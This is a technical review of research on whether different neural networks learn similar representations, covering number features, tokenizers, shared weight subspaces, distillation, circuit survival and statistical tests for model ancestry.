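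One study found strong patterns with periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model it examined, including transformers, Mamba models and word embeddings that predate large language models. The same periods appeared in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, with no model involved, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others. A researcher who found these patterns in all of twenty models might therefore only have rediscovered a property of the text.

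Fu and colleagues therefore added a stricter test, which is whether a simple linear classifier can read a number's remainder from its embedding. For period 10, the remainder is the last digit. They prove that a periodic pattern is necessary for this but not sufficient. Suppose we sort N numbers into T groups by their remainder after division by T. The strength of the pattern is

Φ = N × (variance between the groups' average embeddings)

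where Φ is the total power at period T and its harmonics, meaning the shorter periods that fit evenly into T. The formula contains nothing about the spread *within* each group. If that spread is large enough, the groups can overlap so much that no linear classifier can separate them, even though their averages differ and the pattern is strong.

To find out what makes the groups separable, Fu and colleagues trained models of about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text, all with the same tokenizer. They scored the classifier from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). With AdamW, a common training algorithm, a transformer scored 72 for the last digit. Two newer recurrent designs, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, scored 70 and 80. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, scored close to 0. The LSTM's periodic pattern was stronger than the transformer's, but its groups overlapped.

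The transformer and the newer recurrent networks both learn the feature, though they handle earlier tokens differently. The text and tokenizer alone don't guarantee it, since the LSTM learned it only after Fu and colleagues added residual connections, which carry information past a layer unchanged. This complicates the comparison of Pythia with Mamba. Both have residual connections, so they may share the part of the design that produces the feature despite their different architectures.

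The training data mattered as well. When Fu and colleagues swapped the numbers in one passage for those in another, which broke their connection with the surrounding words, a transformer's score fell from 85 to 29. These runs used a different training algorithm, Muon, which gave the transformer a higher baseline score. When they replaced every number with one drawn at random according to overall frequency, the score fell to chance. The periodic patterns survived both changes, so comparing only the patterns would have missed a large difference in what the models learned.

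### When tokens turn addition into clock arithmetic

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers only on addition. Their tokenizer cuts long numbers into groups of three digits, which changes the problem. In 487,650 + 268,900 = 756,550, the last token of the answer is 550, because 650 + 900 = 1,550 and the thousand carries over. To produce each token, the network has to add and keep the remainder after dividing by 1,000. The periods 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1,000 evenly.

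When the numbers being added had up to nine digits, the networks learned nearly perfect features for all three periods with either training algorithm. When each number and the answer fit into a single token, no sum wrapped around. The networks' representations then varied with the seed and the training algorithm, and the classifiers' accuracy stayed near chance.

Fu and colleagues conclude that the tokenizer determines whether the models converge. Their account of the mechanism is convincing, but this comparison changed more than the tokenizer. The longer sums also gave the networks many more distinct problems than the single-token sums, of which there were only about 500,000, so a network could have memorised more of the shorter ones.

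Changing the number system also changed the features. Networks trained to add six-digit numbers in base 15 learned features with periods 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the patterns had arbitrary frequencies and the classifiers did no better than chance. So the periods that look universal in ordinary models partly reflect our use of base 10.

Fu and colleagues compare their results to convergent evolution, where unrelated animals develop similar organs under similar pressures. They say the pressures on the models come from the training data and the tokenizer. The features are therefore evidence of universality among models that face those pressures, a narrower population than all models that process numbers.

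### Four models from four developers

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) reports that architecture predicts similarity better than the developer or the source of the training data. He compared Qwen2-0.5B from Alibaba, Phi-3-mini from Microsoft, Mistral-7B from Mistral AI and FLAN-T5-base from Google. In the first three, each token can draw only on earlier tokens, while in FLAN-T5's encoder, the part he examined, it can also draw on later ones. He averaged the activations over the tokens of each word or phrase, so the models didn't need a common tokenizer.

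In the middle layers, CKA was between 0.16 and 0.42 among Qwen2, Phi-3 and Mistral, but 0.11 or less between any of them and FLAN-T5. One would expect this difference if the direction of attention mattered.

Four models are too few to support the conclusion. No two come from the same developer, so the study can't measure how much more alike two models from one developer would be. All three pairs with different architectures include FLAN-T5, which also differs in its training objective. If FLAN-T5 is unusual for any reason, all three scores will be low. A permutation test that shuffled whole models would have only four ways to choose the odd one out, so its p-value could not fall below 1/4.

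The choice of similarity score also matters. Nearest-neighbour overlap was 0.19 to 0.43 among the first three models and 0.10 to 0.40 for pairs with FLAN-T5, which Cárdenas Piepereit calls inconclusive. He also found that CKA was badly distorted, with a similarity of about 0.8 between untrained versions of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, compared with 0.01 between the trained ones. He attributes this to a few very large activations, so he used nearest-neighbour overlap as his main score.

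Cárdenas Piepereit also tested whether one model can use another's activations, by training a small network to translate activations from one model to another. The test was whether the translated activations for a question were closer to the target model's own activations for that question than to any of the other 19 candidates. They were closest in 45% to 50% of cases for the three pairs without FLAN-T5, but in only 5% of cases from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5, which is the rate expected by chance.

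He then inserted the translated activations into the target model while it generated text, and checked whether the text resembled the original question more than the others. This worked for one of the three model pairs. From Qwen2 to Phi-3, it succeeded in 23% of 30 trials, compared with none when he inserted activations for the wrong question (p = 0.047 after correction). Both transfers into Mistral failed. The positive result is weaker than it looks, because the 30 trials used only ten questions, three times each. The failures suggest that a model may not be able to use another model's activations even when they are similar enough to translate.

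### Fourteen tokenizers

TokSuite comes closest to isolating the tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models with the tokenizers of existing models, including GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and ByT5, which reads text byte by byte. All 14 share the same architecture, with about a billion parameters outside the embeddings, and the same training mixture of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi text.

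The models also have the same starting weights. Each vocabulary needs its own embeddings, so Altıntaş and colleagues merged all the vocabularies into one list and gave each entry a single starting vector. If two tokenizers both contain the token "dog", the two models start with the same vector for it.

Apart from their tokenizers, the models differ only in how much text they trained on. Each used about 100 billion tokens, but a token can represent more text in one vocabulary than in another, so the ByT5 model trained on about 100 gigabytes of text and the Gemma 2 model on about 471. Altıntaş and colleagues also trained four models on equal amounts of text and found that the amount did not explain the differences in robustness they report.

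The researchers measured those differences in behaviour by asking simple questions that most of the models answered correctly, then introducing typing errors, missing accents, unusual formatting and other changes. Averaged over the types of change, accuracy fell by between 17% and 27% depending on the tokenizer. The drop was smallest for TokenMonster, whose 32,000-entry vocabulary was built only from English text. Decorative Unicode characters lowered accuracy by 53% on average, but by only 11% with XGLM's tokenizer, because one step in that tokenizer converts them to plain characters.

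Small differences between the tokenizers are harder to interpret because each has only one main model. The uncertainty estimates come from resampling the results thousands of times, which does not measure how much a second training run would differ. The tokenizers also differ in several ways, such as vocabulary size and how they split numbers, so a difference between the models can't be attributed to any one property.

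The similarity of the 14 models helps isolate the tokenizer's effect but limits what they can show about universality. If a feature appears in the model with Llama's tokenizer but not in the one with ByT5's, their shared architecture, starting weights and data mixture can't explain the difference. The tokenizer is the main candidate, though chance or the amount of text could also be responsible. If the feature appears in all 14, it doesn't depend on any one of these tokenizers, but anything the models share could still have produced it. Because even their starting weights are the same, the models are in one respect less varied than 14 seeds of a single model.

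Nobody appears to have published a comparison of these models' internal features. The closest work is on an older pair, mT5 and ByT5, which Altıntaş and colleagues describe as sharing architecture and data but not tokenization. They report that Dang and colleagues found in 2025 that ByT5 needs more layers to encode the structure of words. This is plausible because a model that reads bytes must first assemble them into larger units. Comparing the two models at the same layer could therefore miss a feature that both have.

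Comparing features across the 14 models would require aligning text that they tokenize differently. Researchers could record a feature's activity at the last token of each word, or average it over the word's tokens. Single-token features would then no longer match automatically, so any remaining agreement would be more informative.

Other collections could support the same kind of test. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) uses three sets of models that differ only in their tokenizers, though it too is about performance. In *Tokenizer ablations*, a public collection of 220 models, all the models within one training regime read the same documents in the same order, so the number of tokens varies instead of the amount of text.

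### What each study varied

The studies cover different parts of the problem. In the table, "held fixed" includes any condition that was the same across the compared models, even if the researchers did not choose it.

| Study | Models compared | What varied | What was held fixed | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Pythia and Mamba (main comparison) | Architecture, depth, starting weights | Corpus, tokenizer, use of residual connections | Autoencoder features, one circuit |
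| Lan and colleagues | Six pairs, each from one family | Size, generation or fine-tuning | Developer, tokenizer, transformer architecture; corpus for Pythia | Arrangement of autoencoder features |
| Fu and colleagues, web text | Transformer, two newer recurrent networks, LSTM | Architecture; in other runs, data or training algorithm | Tokenizer, approximate size; corpus when architecture varied | Number embeddings |
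| Fu and colleagues, addition | Transformers trained on short or long sums | Tokens per number, number of digits, variety of sums | Architecture, way of cutting up numbers | Number embeddings |
| Cárdenas Piepereit | Four models from four developers | Developer, data, size, and direction of attention for one model | Little beyond the general transformer design | Similarity and transfer of activations |
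| Altıntaş and colleagues | 14 models | Tokenizer, amount of text | Architecture, data mixture, starting weights, number of training tokens | Behaviour only |

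## Shared weights and shared teachers

Two models can differ in their training text, tokenizer and even architecture and still be related, because developers often build new models from old ones. A fine-tuned model starts with the old model's weights, and therefore its features, whereas a distilled student trained only on its teacher's outputs has to learn its own way of producing them.

### Shared directions in more than 1,200 models

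*The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) makes one of the broadest recent claims of universality, and it relies mostly on fine-tuned models. It reports that networks of one architecture end up in the same small part of the space of possible weights, largely regardless of starting weights, task or data. The researchers examined more than 1,200 models. They analyzed each architecture separately because they know of no way to compare such spaces across architectures.

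Their method has five steps:

1. Take the weights of one layer from every model and stack them.
2. Subtract the mean.
3. Use a singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the stacked weights vary most, and rank them by how much of the variation each explains.
4. Keep the top directions, for example enough to explain 90% of the variation.
5. Rebuild each model's layer as the mean plus that model's own mixture of the kept directions, and test whether the rebuilt model still works.

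Models share a low-dimensional subspace if a few directions are enough to rebuild their weights. Kaushik and colleagues found such a subspace in every collection of models they tried. For about 500 vision transformers, which classify images, they needed only 16 directions per layer. The rebuilt models were 94.1% accurate, compared with 94.4% for the originals. For a few models that they had not used to find the directions, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.8%.

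The largest collection of language models was a set of 500 adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a frozen model. For each weight matrix W₀, it contains two thin matrices, B and A, and the adapted model uses W₀ + BA. Most of the variation among the 500 adapters lay in 16 or fewer directions per layer. When Kaushik and colleagues rebuilt adapters from the remaining directions, performance dropped sharply, so performance on the tasks depends on the top directions. They suggest that each architecture may have an ideal subspace that its models converge towards.

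### Where the models came from

Nearly all of these models probably have close relatives in their own collection.

| Collection | Models | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B adapters | 500 | One Mistral-7B-Instruct model |
| Vision transformers | About 500 | Probably one public model in most cases |
| GPT-2 models | 177 | Probably GPT-2 in most cases |
| Llama 3 8B models | 50 | Fine-tuned from Llama 3 8B |
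| StyleGAN2 image generators | 20 | Partly separate random starts, a few fine-tuned |
| Generators of 3D shapes | 20 | Separate random starts |
| ResNet-50 image classifiers | 9 | Separate random starts |

There were also some Flan-T5 language models, all trained on one set of tasks, and adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion XL.

The vision transformers are the least clear case. Kaushik and colleagues describe them as having varied initialisations, but in the title of their list they call them fine-tuned models and give the name vit-base-patch16-224, which is also the name of a public model from Google. Many entries have names like "vit-base-patch16-224-finetuned-flowers". Some seem even more closely related, such as five numbered folds of what looks like a single experiment. The names suggest that most of the models started from the Google model, though a few may have started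 elsewhere.

Models that started from the same weights can share directions without having converged on anything. We can write the weights of fine-tuned model m as W₀ + Δₘ, where W₀ is the common starting point and Δₘ is the change from fine-tuning. If the method compresses only the rows or only the columns of the weight matrix, the mean it subtracts in the second step is a single vector, and nearly all of W₀ remains in the stack, once for every model. Suppose each change is 5% as large as W₀ and the changes have nothing in common. W₀ then accounts for 1/(1 + 0.05²), or about 99.8%, of the squared size of the weights, and the method will find strongly shared directions that come from W₀.

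If the method compresses both rows and columns, the mean is a whole matrix, close to W₀ plus the average change. Subtracting the mean removes W₀ from the search for shared directions, but the last step adds the mean back. Every rebuilt model then contains nearly the complete base model, so it may perform well even if the 16 directions capture its own changes poorly.

Adapters avoid both problems because they contain only the changes. But the changes themselves may also depend on the common start, as a proposition that Kaushik and colleagues prove helps to explain. When fine-tuning changes the weights θ only slightly from their starting values θ₀, the output for an input x is approximately

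f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + φ(x) · (θ − θ₀)

where φ(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, taken at θ₀. Gradient descent on this approximate model can only add multiples of the vectors φ(x) to the weights. These vectors depend on the starting weights as well as the input, so 500 adapters for one Mistral model draw their changes from a common stock of directions, even if their tasks are unrelated. A Mistral model pretrained from another seed would offer a different stock.

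The adapters' random initialization could also contribute. Developers normally initialize A with random values and B with zeros. The 500 adapters have rank 16, so A has 16 rows. If all the runs used the same seed, A began with the same 16 rows in every adapter, and these would show up as 16 shared directions unless training changed them a lot. This would be easy to check by analysing A and B separately or by comparing adapters with known seeds.

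Testing on models left out of the pool doesn't answer the objection that the pooled models aren't independent, because the held-out models come from the same lineages. An adapter for a new task is still an adapter for the same Mistral model. The 500 adapters are a large sample for a claim about what fine-tuning does to that model, but they belong to a single lineage, so the effective sample size for a claim about networks in general is far below 500.

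### Networks trained from scratch

Kaushik and colleagues also tested nine ResNet-50 classifiers that could not have inherited their weights, since each was trained from its own random start on a different dataset. The datasets included photographs of objects, places, species and faces, as well as medical scans and house numbers. For each of five target models, they found the shared directions using the other eight models, rebuilt the target from those directions, and measured its accuracy without further training. They repeated the test with the target included in the pool. The original models averaged 81.00% accuracy.

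| Share of variation kept | Accuracy, target in the pool | Accuracy, target left out |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62.71% | 56.69% |
| 70% | 71.56% | 69.97% |
| 80% | 78.26% | 77.91% |
| 90% | 80.45% | 80.41% |
| 95% | 80.85% | 80.85% |

Kaushik and colleagues emphasise the 77.91% figure for targets left out of the pool. They regard it as something like a lower bound, because nine models are too few to estimate the subspace well. Their suitability score, which takes into account the number and apparent quality of the models, was only 0.018 for this collection. They expect the rebuilt networks to come closer to the originals with more and better models.

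There is good evidence that some shared directions do not come from inheritance. Leaving the target network out of the pool makes almost no difference once the method keeps 80% of the variation, so eight unrelated networks supply nearly everything needed to approximate the ninth. The difference is about six points when the method keeps only 60%.

However, the experiment tests a much narrower claim than the one about transformers. A convolutional layer contains a small filter, or kernel, for every pair of input and output channels. Kaushik and colleagues looked for shared directions among these kernels, most of which contain nine numbers (3 by 3) or one. Any subspace they find for 3-by-3 kernels therefore lies within a space of only nine dimensions, whereas the weight matrices of a vision transformer have hundreds of rows and columns.

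In a follow-up experiment that retrained the mixtures, keeping 80% of the variation left 2.1 million adjustable numbers. A ResNet-50 has about 1.26 million 3-by-3 kernels, so each kernel kept fewer than two of its nine directions on average. But every kernel still had its own mixture, so the strength of the connection between any two channels remained specific to each network. The method also can't compress single-number kernels, which make up slightly more than half of a ResNet-50's convolutional weights.

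The result shows that separately initialized networks use the same few local patterns, such as a uniform patch or a change from light to dark. Guth and Ménard found much the same thing in the filters of other convolutional networks, including some trained on random labels. This is a form of convergence, but networks could share all these patterns and still connect them into different circuits.

Image generators provide similar evidence. Kaushik and colleagues collected 20 StyleGAN2 models, for subjects from faces to maps, and rebuilt nine of the layers using directions from the other 19 models. On average, a standard image-quality score hardly changed (3.208 before and 3.204 after). The images changed somewhat more, with a typical pixel error of about a tenth of the full brightness range. These layers again consist of 3-by-3 kernels, and a few of the models were fine-tuned rather than trained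 from scratch.

Only the generators of 3D shapes test whole weight matrices from separate random starts. Each of the 20 networks learned a single shape. Kaushik and colleagues rebuilt the networks from directions that kept 95% of the variation, and the average distance from the true shapes rose from 0.051 to 0.087, with a large spread between models. They label the examples they show as ones where the target was in the pool of models. At the 95% setting, a pool loses only 5% of the variation on average whether or not its models have anything in common, so the number of directions needed to reach 95% would be more informative than the quality of the shapes.

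Kaushik and colleagues also prove that two networks trained on separate samples from one source will have similar main weight directions in each layer if, among other conditions, training always selects the main directions of that layer's inputs. They say that establishing this condition for a broad range of networks remains an open problem. The theorem also requires a common data source, so it can't explain agreement between networks trained on unrelated data.

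The experiments from random starts answer the objection for small kernels but not for the transformers, which make up about 96% of the models in the table. Kaushik and colleagues leave isolating the individual factors to future work. For the vision transformers, that would mean fine-tuning several separately pretrained models on the same tasks and checking whether the directions agree across starting points. The memory savings, which they put at more than a hundredfold, don't depend on the answer, because a method can compress related models efficiently whatever made them similar.

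### What outputs reveal about representations

A student model that starts from random weights inherits nothing directly from its teacher. Whether it develops the teacher's representations depends partly on how closely it must match the teacher's outputs, and on how one measures the match.

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) analyses the last step of a language model, when the model has turned the text x into a vector f(x) and has another vector g(y) for every possible next token y. The products f(x) · g(y) are called logits, and the probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)). Earlier theory had shown that if two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every text, their final representations f(x) and f′(x) are the same up to a linear change of coordinates, meaning that f(x) = A f′(x) for some fixed invertible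 matrix A. This result requires the vectors to have the same number of dimensions in both models and to make use of all of them.

Real students only approximate their teachers. Distillation usually minimises the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the sum of p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)) over all tokens, where p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. Each term is weighted by the teacher's probability, so errors on tokens with a low teacher probability add almost nothing to the total. If the teacher gives a token a probability of one in a million and the student gives it one in a billion, the divergence rises by only about 0.000006, but the logarithms of the two probabilities differ by 6.9, which is a large difference in logits. Two models that disagree mainly on unlikely tokens can therefore have an arbitrarily small divergence even when no linear map brings their representations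 close together.

Nielsen and colleagues instead measure the distance between the logits, averaged over texts. They prove that if this distance is small enough, the final representations must be close to linear transformations of each other. A small KL divergence provides a similar guarantee only if no probability falls below some minimum τ. In that case,

(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL divergence

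With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the bound multiplies the divergence by about 23 million. Even a divergence of 0.01 then allows a squared logit distance of up to about 234,000, which makes the guarantee too loose to be useful for language models. Nielsen and colleagues show that the dependence on τ can't be improved much.

They also trained students on artificial data and on images, some to match the teacher's logits and others to minimise the KL divergence. The students that matched logits had representations more like the teacher's. In one experiment, a linear classifier could read concepts such as visual attributes from these students' representations, but did very poorly on those of the students trained with KL divergence.

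The theory covers only the final representation, so two models with identical outputs could still use different circuits in earlier layers, as did the networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained to compose permutations. Even without a theoretical guarantee, students may learn their teachers' features in practice, since those features may be the easiest way to reproduce the teachers' answers.

### GPT-2 and a student half as deep

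A distilled model can start from its teacher's weights as well as learn from its outputs. DistilGPT-2 has six layers, half as many as its teacher, GPT-2. Its developers copied its starting weights from every other layer of GPT-2, then trained it both to predict text and to match GPT-2's probabilities. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, tested whether two of GPT-2's known circuits are still present in DistilGPT-2.

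The student's overall representations remain similar to its teacher's when layers are paired by relative depth. CKA is 0.9998 between the first layers and 0.79 between the last. The student's last layer has a CKA of only 0.31 with the GPT-2 layer of the same number. The student seems to go through much the same stages as its teacher in half as many layers.

The first is the circuit that Zhang and colleagues also studied, which picks the right name to follow "Susan gave a drink to". GPT-2 preferred the right name in 94.8% of the test sentences and DistilGPT-2 in only 35.2%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest, without testing it, that DistilGPT-2 may favour whichever name appears more often, which in these sentences is always the wrong one. They also looked for DistilGPT-2 heads that copy the right name into the answer, as some GPT-2 heads do. Some DistilGPT-2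 heads had attention patterns similar to those of the GPT-2 heads, but none attended selectively to the right name.

The second circuit completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. DistilGPT-2, the student, was right 87.3% of the time, compared with 94.0% for GPT-2. In GPT-2, head 1 in layer 9 attends to the starting year and contributes to the comparison. In DistilGPT-2, head 1 in layer 4 has almost the same attention pattern, with an average correlation of 0.945.

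Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe this as the student actively remapping the circuit into its shallower network. A simpler explanation is that the student inherited the head because its layer 4 began as a copy of GPT-2's layer 9. That would explain why the two layers correspond in relative depth and why the head has the same number in both models. If so, the head didn't move during training, and finding it in both models is no evidence that networks tend to develop it.

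The loss of the name circuit is more informative, because it shows that inherited weights don't always preserve a circuit. Faumi and Sumanathilaka propose that a circuit survives if its steps fit into the student's depth. The distilled Chinese model in Zhang and colleagues' study is consistent with this, since it had largely the same name circuit and as many layers as GPT-2 small. But two circuits in one student are too few to establish a rule. Faumi and Sumanathilaka also didn't intervene on the student's comparison head, so the evidence for its role comes only from its attention pattern and its direct contribution to the output.

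### A test of shared teachers

If distillation makes many models agree, models trained without a teacher should fit the common pattern less well. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) tested this prediction on 14 language models from six families, all with fewer than 4 billion parameters. He reports registering the hypothesis in advance.

The pattern concerns how models represent whether a statement is true. Vicidomini used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." He recorded each model's activations at the full stop, subtracted those for the false sentence from those for the true one, and found the main direction of these differences. He did this separately, with 60 pairs each, for 33 kinds of fact, including people's native languages, the makers of products and the continents of places.

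He then calculated the cosine similarity between each pair of a model's 33 directions. The table of similarities shows which kinds of truth the model represents alike, and two models can have similar tables even if their activations have different dimensions or are rotated relative to each other. He compared two models by correlating their tables, leaving out kinds of fact for which truth was barely detectable in either model.

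A table based on 60 pairs is noisy, so Vicidomini rebuilt each table with four samples of sentences and measured how well a model's tables agreed with one another. If this reliability is 0.80 for one model and 0.90 for another, the correlation between the two models can't be expected to exceed √(0.80 × 0.90), or about 0.85. The corrected agreement, which is the observed correlation divided by this ceiling, was positive for all 91 pairs of models and averaged 0.80. Agreement in an early layer was close to zero, so similar wording alone doesn't explain these results.

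Two of the families, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, were distilled from larger models. Meta also pruned Llama 3.2 from Llama 3.1. For comparison, Vicidomini included two models that had no teacher, TinyLlama and OLMo-2, and ranked all 14 models by each one's average agreement with the others.

| Model | Teacher | Average agreement | Rank of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | No | 0.817 | 5 |
| OLMo-2-1B | No | 0.804 | 7 |
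| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 0.789 | 9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Yes | 0.779 | 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Yes | 0.761 | 13 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | Yes | 0.670 | 14 |

The models without a teacher ranked above all four distilled ones, so the result doesn't support the hypothesis. It shows that a network can develop the common arrangement without a teacher. OLMo-2 is a particularly good example because it is the only model from its family in the study, whereas most of the others were compared with other members of their families, which could raise their averages.

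The test can't show that teachers have no effect. The two distilled families have different teachers, and there is little reason to expect a student of Llama 3.1 to resemble a student of a large Gemma model. A better test would compare two students that share a teacher but started from different weights. The exact ranking also means little, because the group without a teacher has only two models and the differences are a few hundredths.

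Vicidomini reports that a classifier that uses a model's activations to predict whether statements are true scores exactly 0.831 on both TinyLlama and Llama-3.2-1B, which have the same architecture and similar sizes. He concludes that distillation had no measurable effect on this property. But the score measures how well the classifier can detect truth, not how different kinds of truth are arranged in the activations. Its sampling error is about 0.02, so the agreement to three decimal places is a coincidence.

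Ancestry did seem to matter in other comparisons. Models from the same family had an average agreement of 0.86, compared with 0.79 across families. Vicidomini puts this difference at 3.8 standard errors, which overstates the evidence because pairs that share a model are not independent. Ten of the 15 pairs within families come from five Qwen models, and the total reaches 15 only if TinyLlama counts as a Llama, although another project trained it from scratch. The closest pair in the study was Qwen2.5-3B and its instruction-tuned version, at 0.98, while Gemma-2-2B and its instruction-tuned version had an agreement of 0.88. Fine-tuning can therefore leave an inherited arrangement almost intact or change it noticeably.

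Models with no common teacher can still share training data. All these models learned from large collections of text that probably overlap, and Vicidomini tested them on facts from a single dataset.

### Students of other companies' models

Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 had teachers from their own companies, but a model can also be distilled from another company's model. The clearest documented cases are the students DeepSeek made by distilling its R1 model into Alibaba's Qwen models and Meta's Llama models. Counting a Qwen-based student and a Llama-based student as one Qwen model and one Llama model overlooks their shared teacher, while counting both as DeepSeek models overlooks the different origins of their weights.

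In that case DeepSeek disclosed the teacher. A developer can also train on answers collected through a rival's public interface, and outsiders may then have only the models' behaviour as evidence. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models from eight companies with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models acted as customer-service agents and used software tools to look up and change bookings, orders and phone contracts.

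Two competent agents will resemble each other simply because the task requires certain actions. Yang and colleagues therefore separated necessary tools, which every successful model used on a given task, from optional ones. To cancel a flight, for example, an agent has to call the cancellation tool, but looking up the booking first is optional. Their score combines agreement on optional tools with similarity in how agents order their actions and reuse earlier results.

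Pairs of models from the same family scored 5.9 percentage points higher on similarity than pairs from different families. Outside Anthropic, the model most similar to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the thinking version of Moonshot's Kimi-K2, which scored 82.7%, compared with 83.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 76.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5. On optional tools alone, Kimi-K2 was more similar to Sonnet 4.5 (82.6%) than Opus 4.1 was (81.0%).

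Yang and colleagues also distilled a model to check the score. By that score, the student became more similar to its teacher after training and less similar to a model that had not taught it. Several older measures of similarity rose for both models, so they may have reflected general improvement instead.

The check shows that distillation can produce this kind of similarity, but it does not establish that distillation caused it in Kimi-K2. Models from two companies could also develop similar habits if the companies trained on the same public examples of tool use or rewarded similar behaviour. The version of Kimi-K2 without thinking agreed with Claude on only 70.2% of optional tools, one of the lowest figures in the study, so the resemblance does not extend to every model Moonshot trained.

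Even proof that one model was trained on a rival's answers would not establish that the two models have the same features. The student usually sees only the text, not the probabilities behind it, and Nielsen and colleagues' results show that models can have very different representations even when their probabilities closely match. Such a student may add very little to a survey of how models behave, but it could count as a largely separate model in a survey of circuits, provided that its weights did not also come from the teacher.

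## How to find out whether two models are related

Researchers need to know which models are related before they can count lineages or choose one model from each, but developers often don't document this. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, listing a model's base model is optional and nobody verifies the entry. *modelDNA* (2026), which describes a tool for tracing ancestry, reports that more than 60% of the models there have no documented parentage. Several teams have therefore developed tests for signs of ancestry in a model's weights or outputs.

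### Testing for separate starting weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests the null hypothesis that two models started from independent random weights. It treats everything else about training as fixed. Two models that started from independent random weights therefore count as independent even if they were trained on the same data or one was the other's teacher.

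The main test relies on a symmetry. Each feed-forward layer of a transformer contains thousands of hidden units, numbered in an arbitrary order. If we reorder the units and move their weights with them, the network still computes the same function. Random initialisation makes every order equally likely, and the usual training algorithms treat all units alike, so reordering the units before training has the same result as reordering them afterwards. A reordered copy of a trained model is therefore as likely an outcome of training as the model itself. Statisticians call such copies exchangeable, and we can make them without retraining.

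To compare models A and B, the reordering test takes four steps:

1. Measure how similar the weights of A and B are, position by position.
2. Reorder A's hidden units at random and measure again.
3. Repeat the second step, for example until there are 99 reordered copies.
4. Count how many of the 100 versions of A, including the original, are at least as similar to B as the original is. The p-value is this number divided by 100.

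If A and B started separately, the original order of A's units is equally likely to take any rank among the 100 versions. If B is a fine-tuned version of A, unit 1 in B still resembles unit 1 in A, so the original order should rank first, giving a p-value of 0.01. The p-value is exact: unrelated models get a value of 0.01 or less only 1% of the time, regardless of their training data. The proof makes assumptions about how A was trained but none about B, so a developer can test someone else's model against their own without having to trust claims about how the other model was trained.

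Smaller p-values would require many more copies, so Zhu and colleagues also use a faster statistic. They pair each hidden unit in A with one in B so that the paired units are as similar as possible overall, then calculate the rank correlation between the units' positions:

r = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (h(h² − 1))

where h is the number of hidden units and dᵢ is the difference in position between the two units in pair i. In related models, most units pair with the unit of the same number, and r is close to 1. In unrelated models, the pairing is a random shuffle, and the distribution of r for random shuffles is well known. Each layer provides a separate p-value, and a standard formula combines them into one.

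Zhu and colleagues applied these tests to 21 open models with the Llama-7B architecture, six of them base models and the rest their fine-tuned descendants. Of the 210 pairs, 69 were related. With the faster statistic, all 69 had p-values below about 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. These pairs included some with Llemma, which was trained on 750 billion more tokens after Llama 2's original training. The p-values of the 141 unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as expected.

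Model names are a poor guide to ancestry. Version 1.5 of the Vicuna chat model descends from Llama 2, but version 1.1 does not, and the tests classified both correctly. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, is related to Meta's Llama 2 70B.

### Models with different architectures

The reordering test requires both models to have the same architecture, and it is easy to evade. Someone can fine-tune a model and then shuffle its hidden units. The shuffling doesn't change the model's outputs, but its units no longer line up with those of the original. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed another test that doesn't depend on the order of the units.

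In Llama models, each hidden unit multiplies two values calculated from the layer's input, a "gate" value and an "up" value, so anyone who reorders the units has to move both together. The double-matching test pairs the units of two models by their gate values, pairs them again by their up values, and measures how well the two pairings agree. If the models are related, each unit should be paired with its true counterpart both times, even if the units have been reordered.

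This test does not produce exact p-values. The argument for the reordering test relied on the numbering being arbitrary, so it does not apply to a test that ignores the numbering. If two unrelated networks had developed some of the same units, both pairings might match those units, and the networks would look related. This does not seem to happen much in practice, since the scores of the 141 unrelated pairs were again spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1.

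Zhu and colleagues also trained two 7-billion-parameter OLMo models on the same dataset, with different starting weights and data orders. The double-matching scores at four points in training were 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03. In four independent tests, a score as low as 0.03 would occur by chance about 10% of the time, so it is not alarming. But the comparison stopped after 18 billion tokens, less than 1% of what Llama 2 was trained on. Two fully trained models that share a dataset would be a better check.

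For layers without gates, the researchers first train a small gated network to imitate each model's layer, then compare the imitations. This method correctly linked GPT-2 to DistilGPT-2. But DistilGPT-2 began with copies of GPT-2's layers, so the link reflects inherited weights and doesn't show that the test can detect distillation.

The test can also compare individual layers. It showed which layers of Llama 3.1 8B were probably used to initialize the smaller Llama 3.2 models, and that the hidden units Meta kept came from throughout each layer. However, neither test shows whether one model descends from the other or both descend from a third.

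### Weight patterns that unrelated networks share

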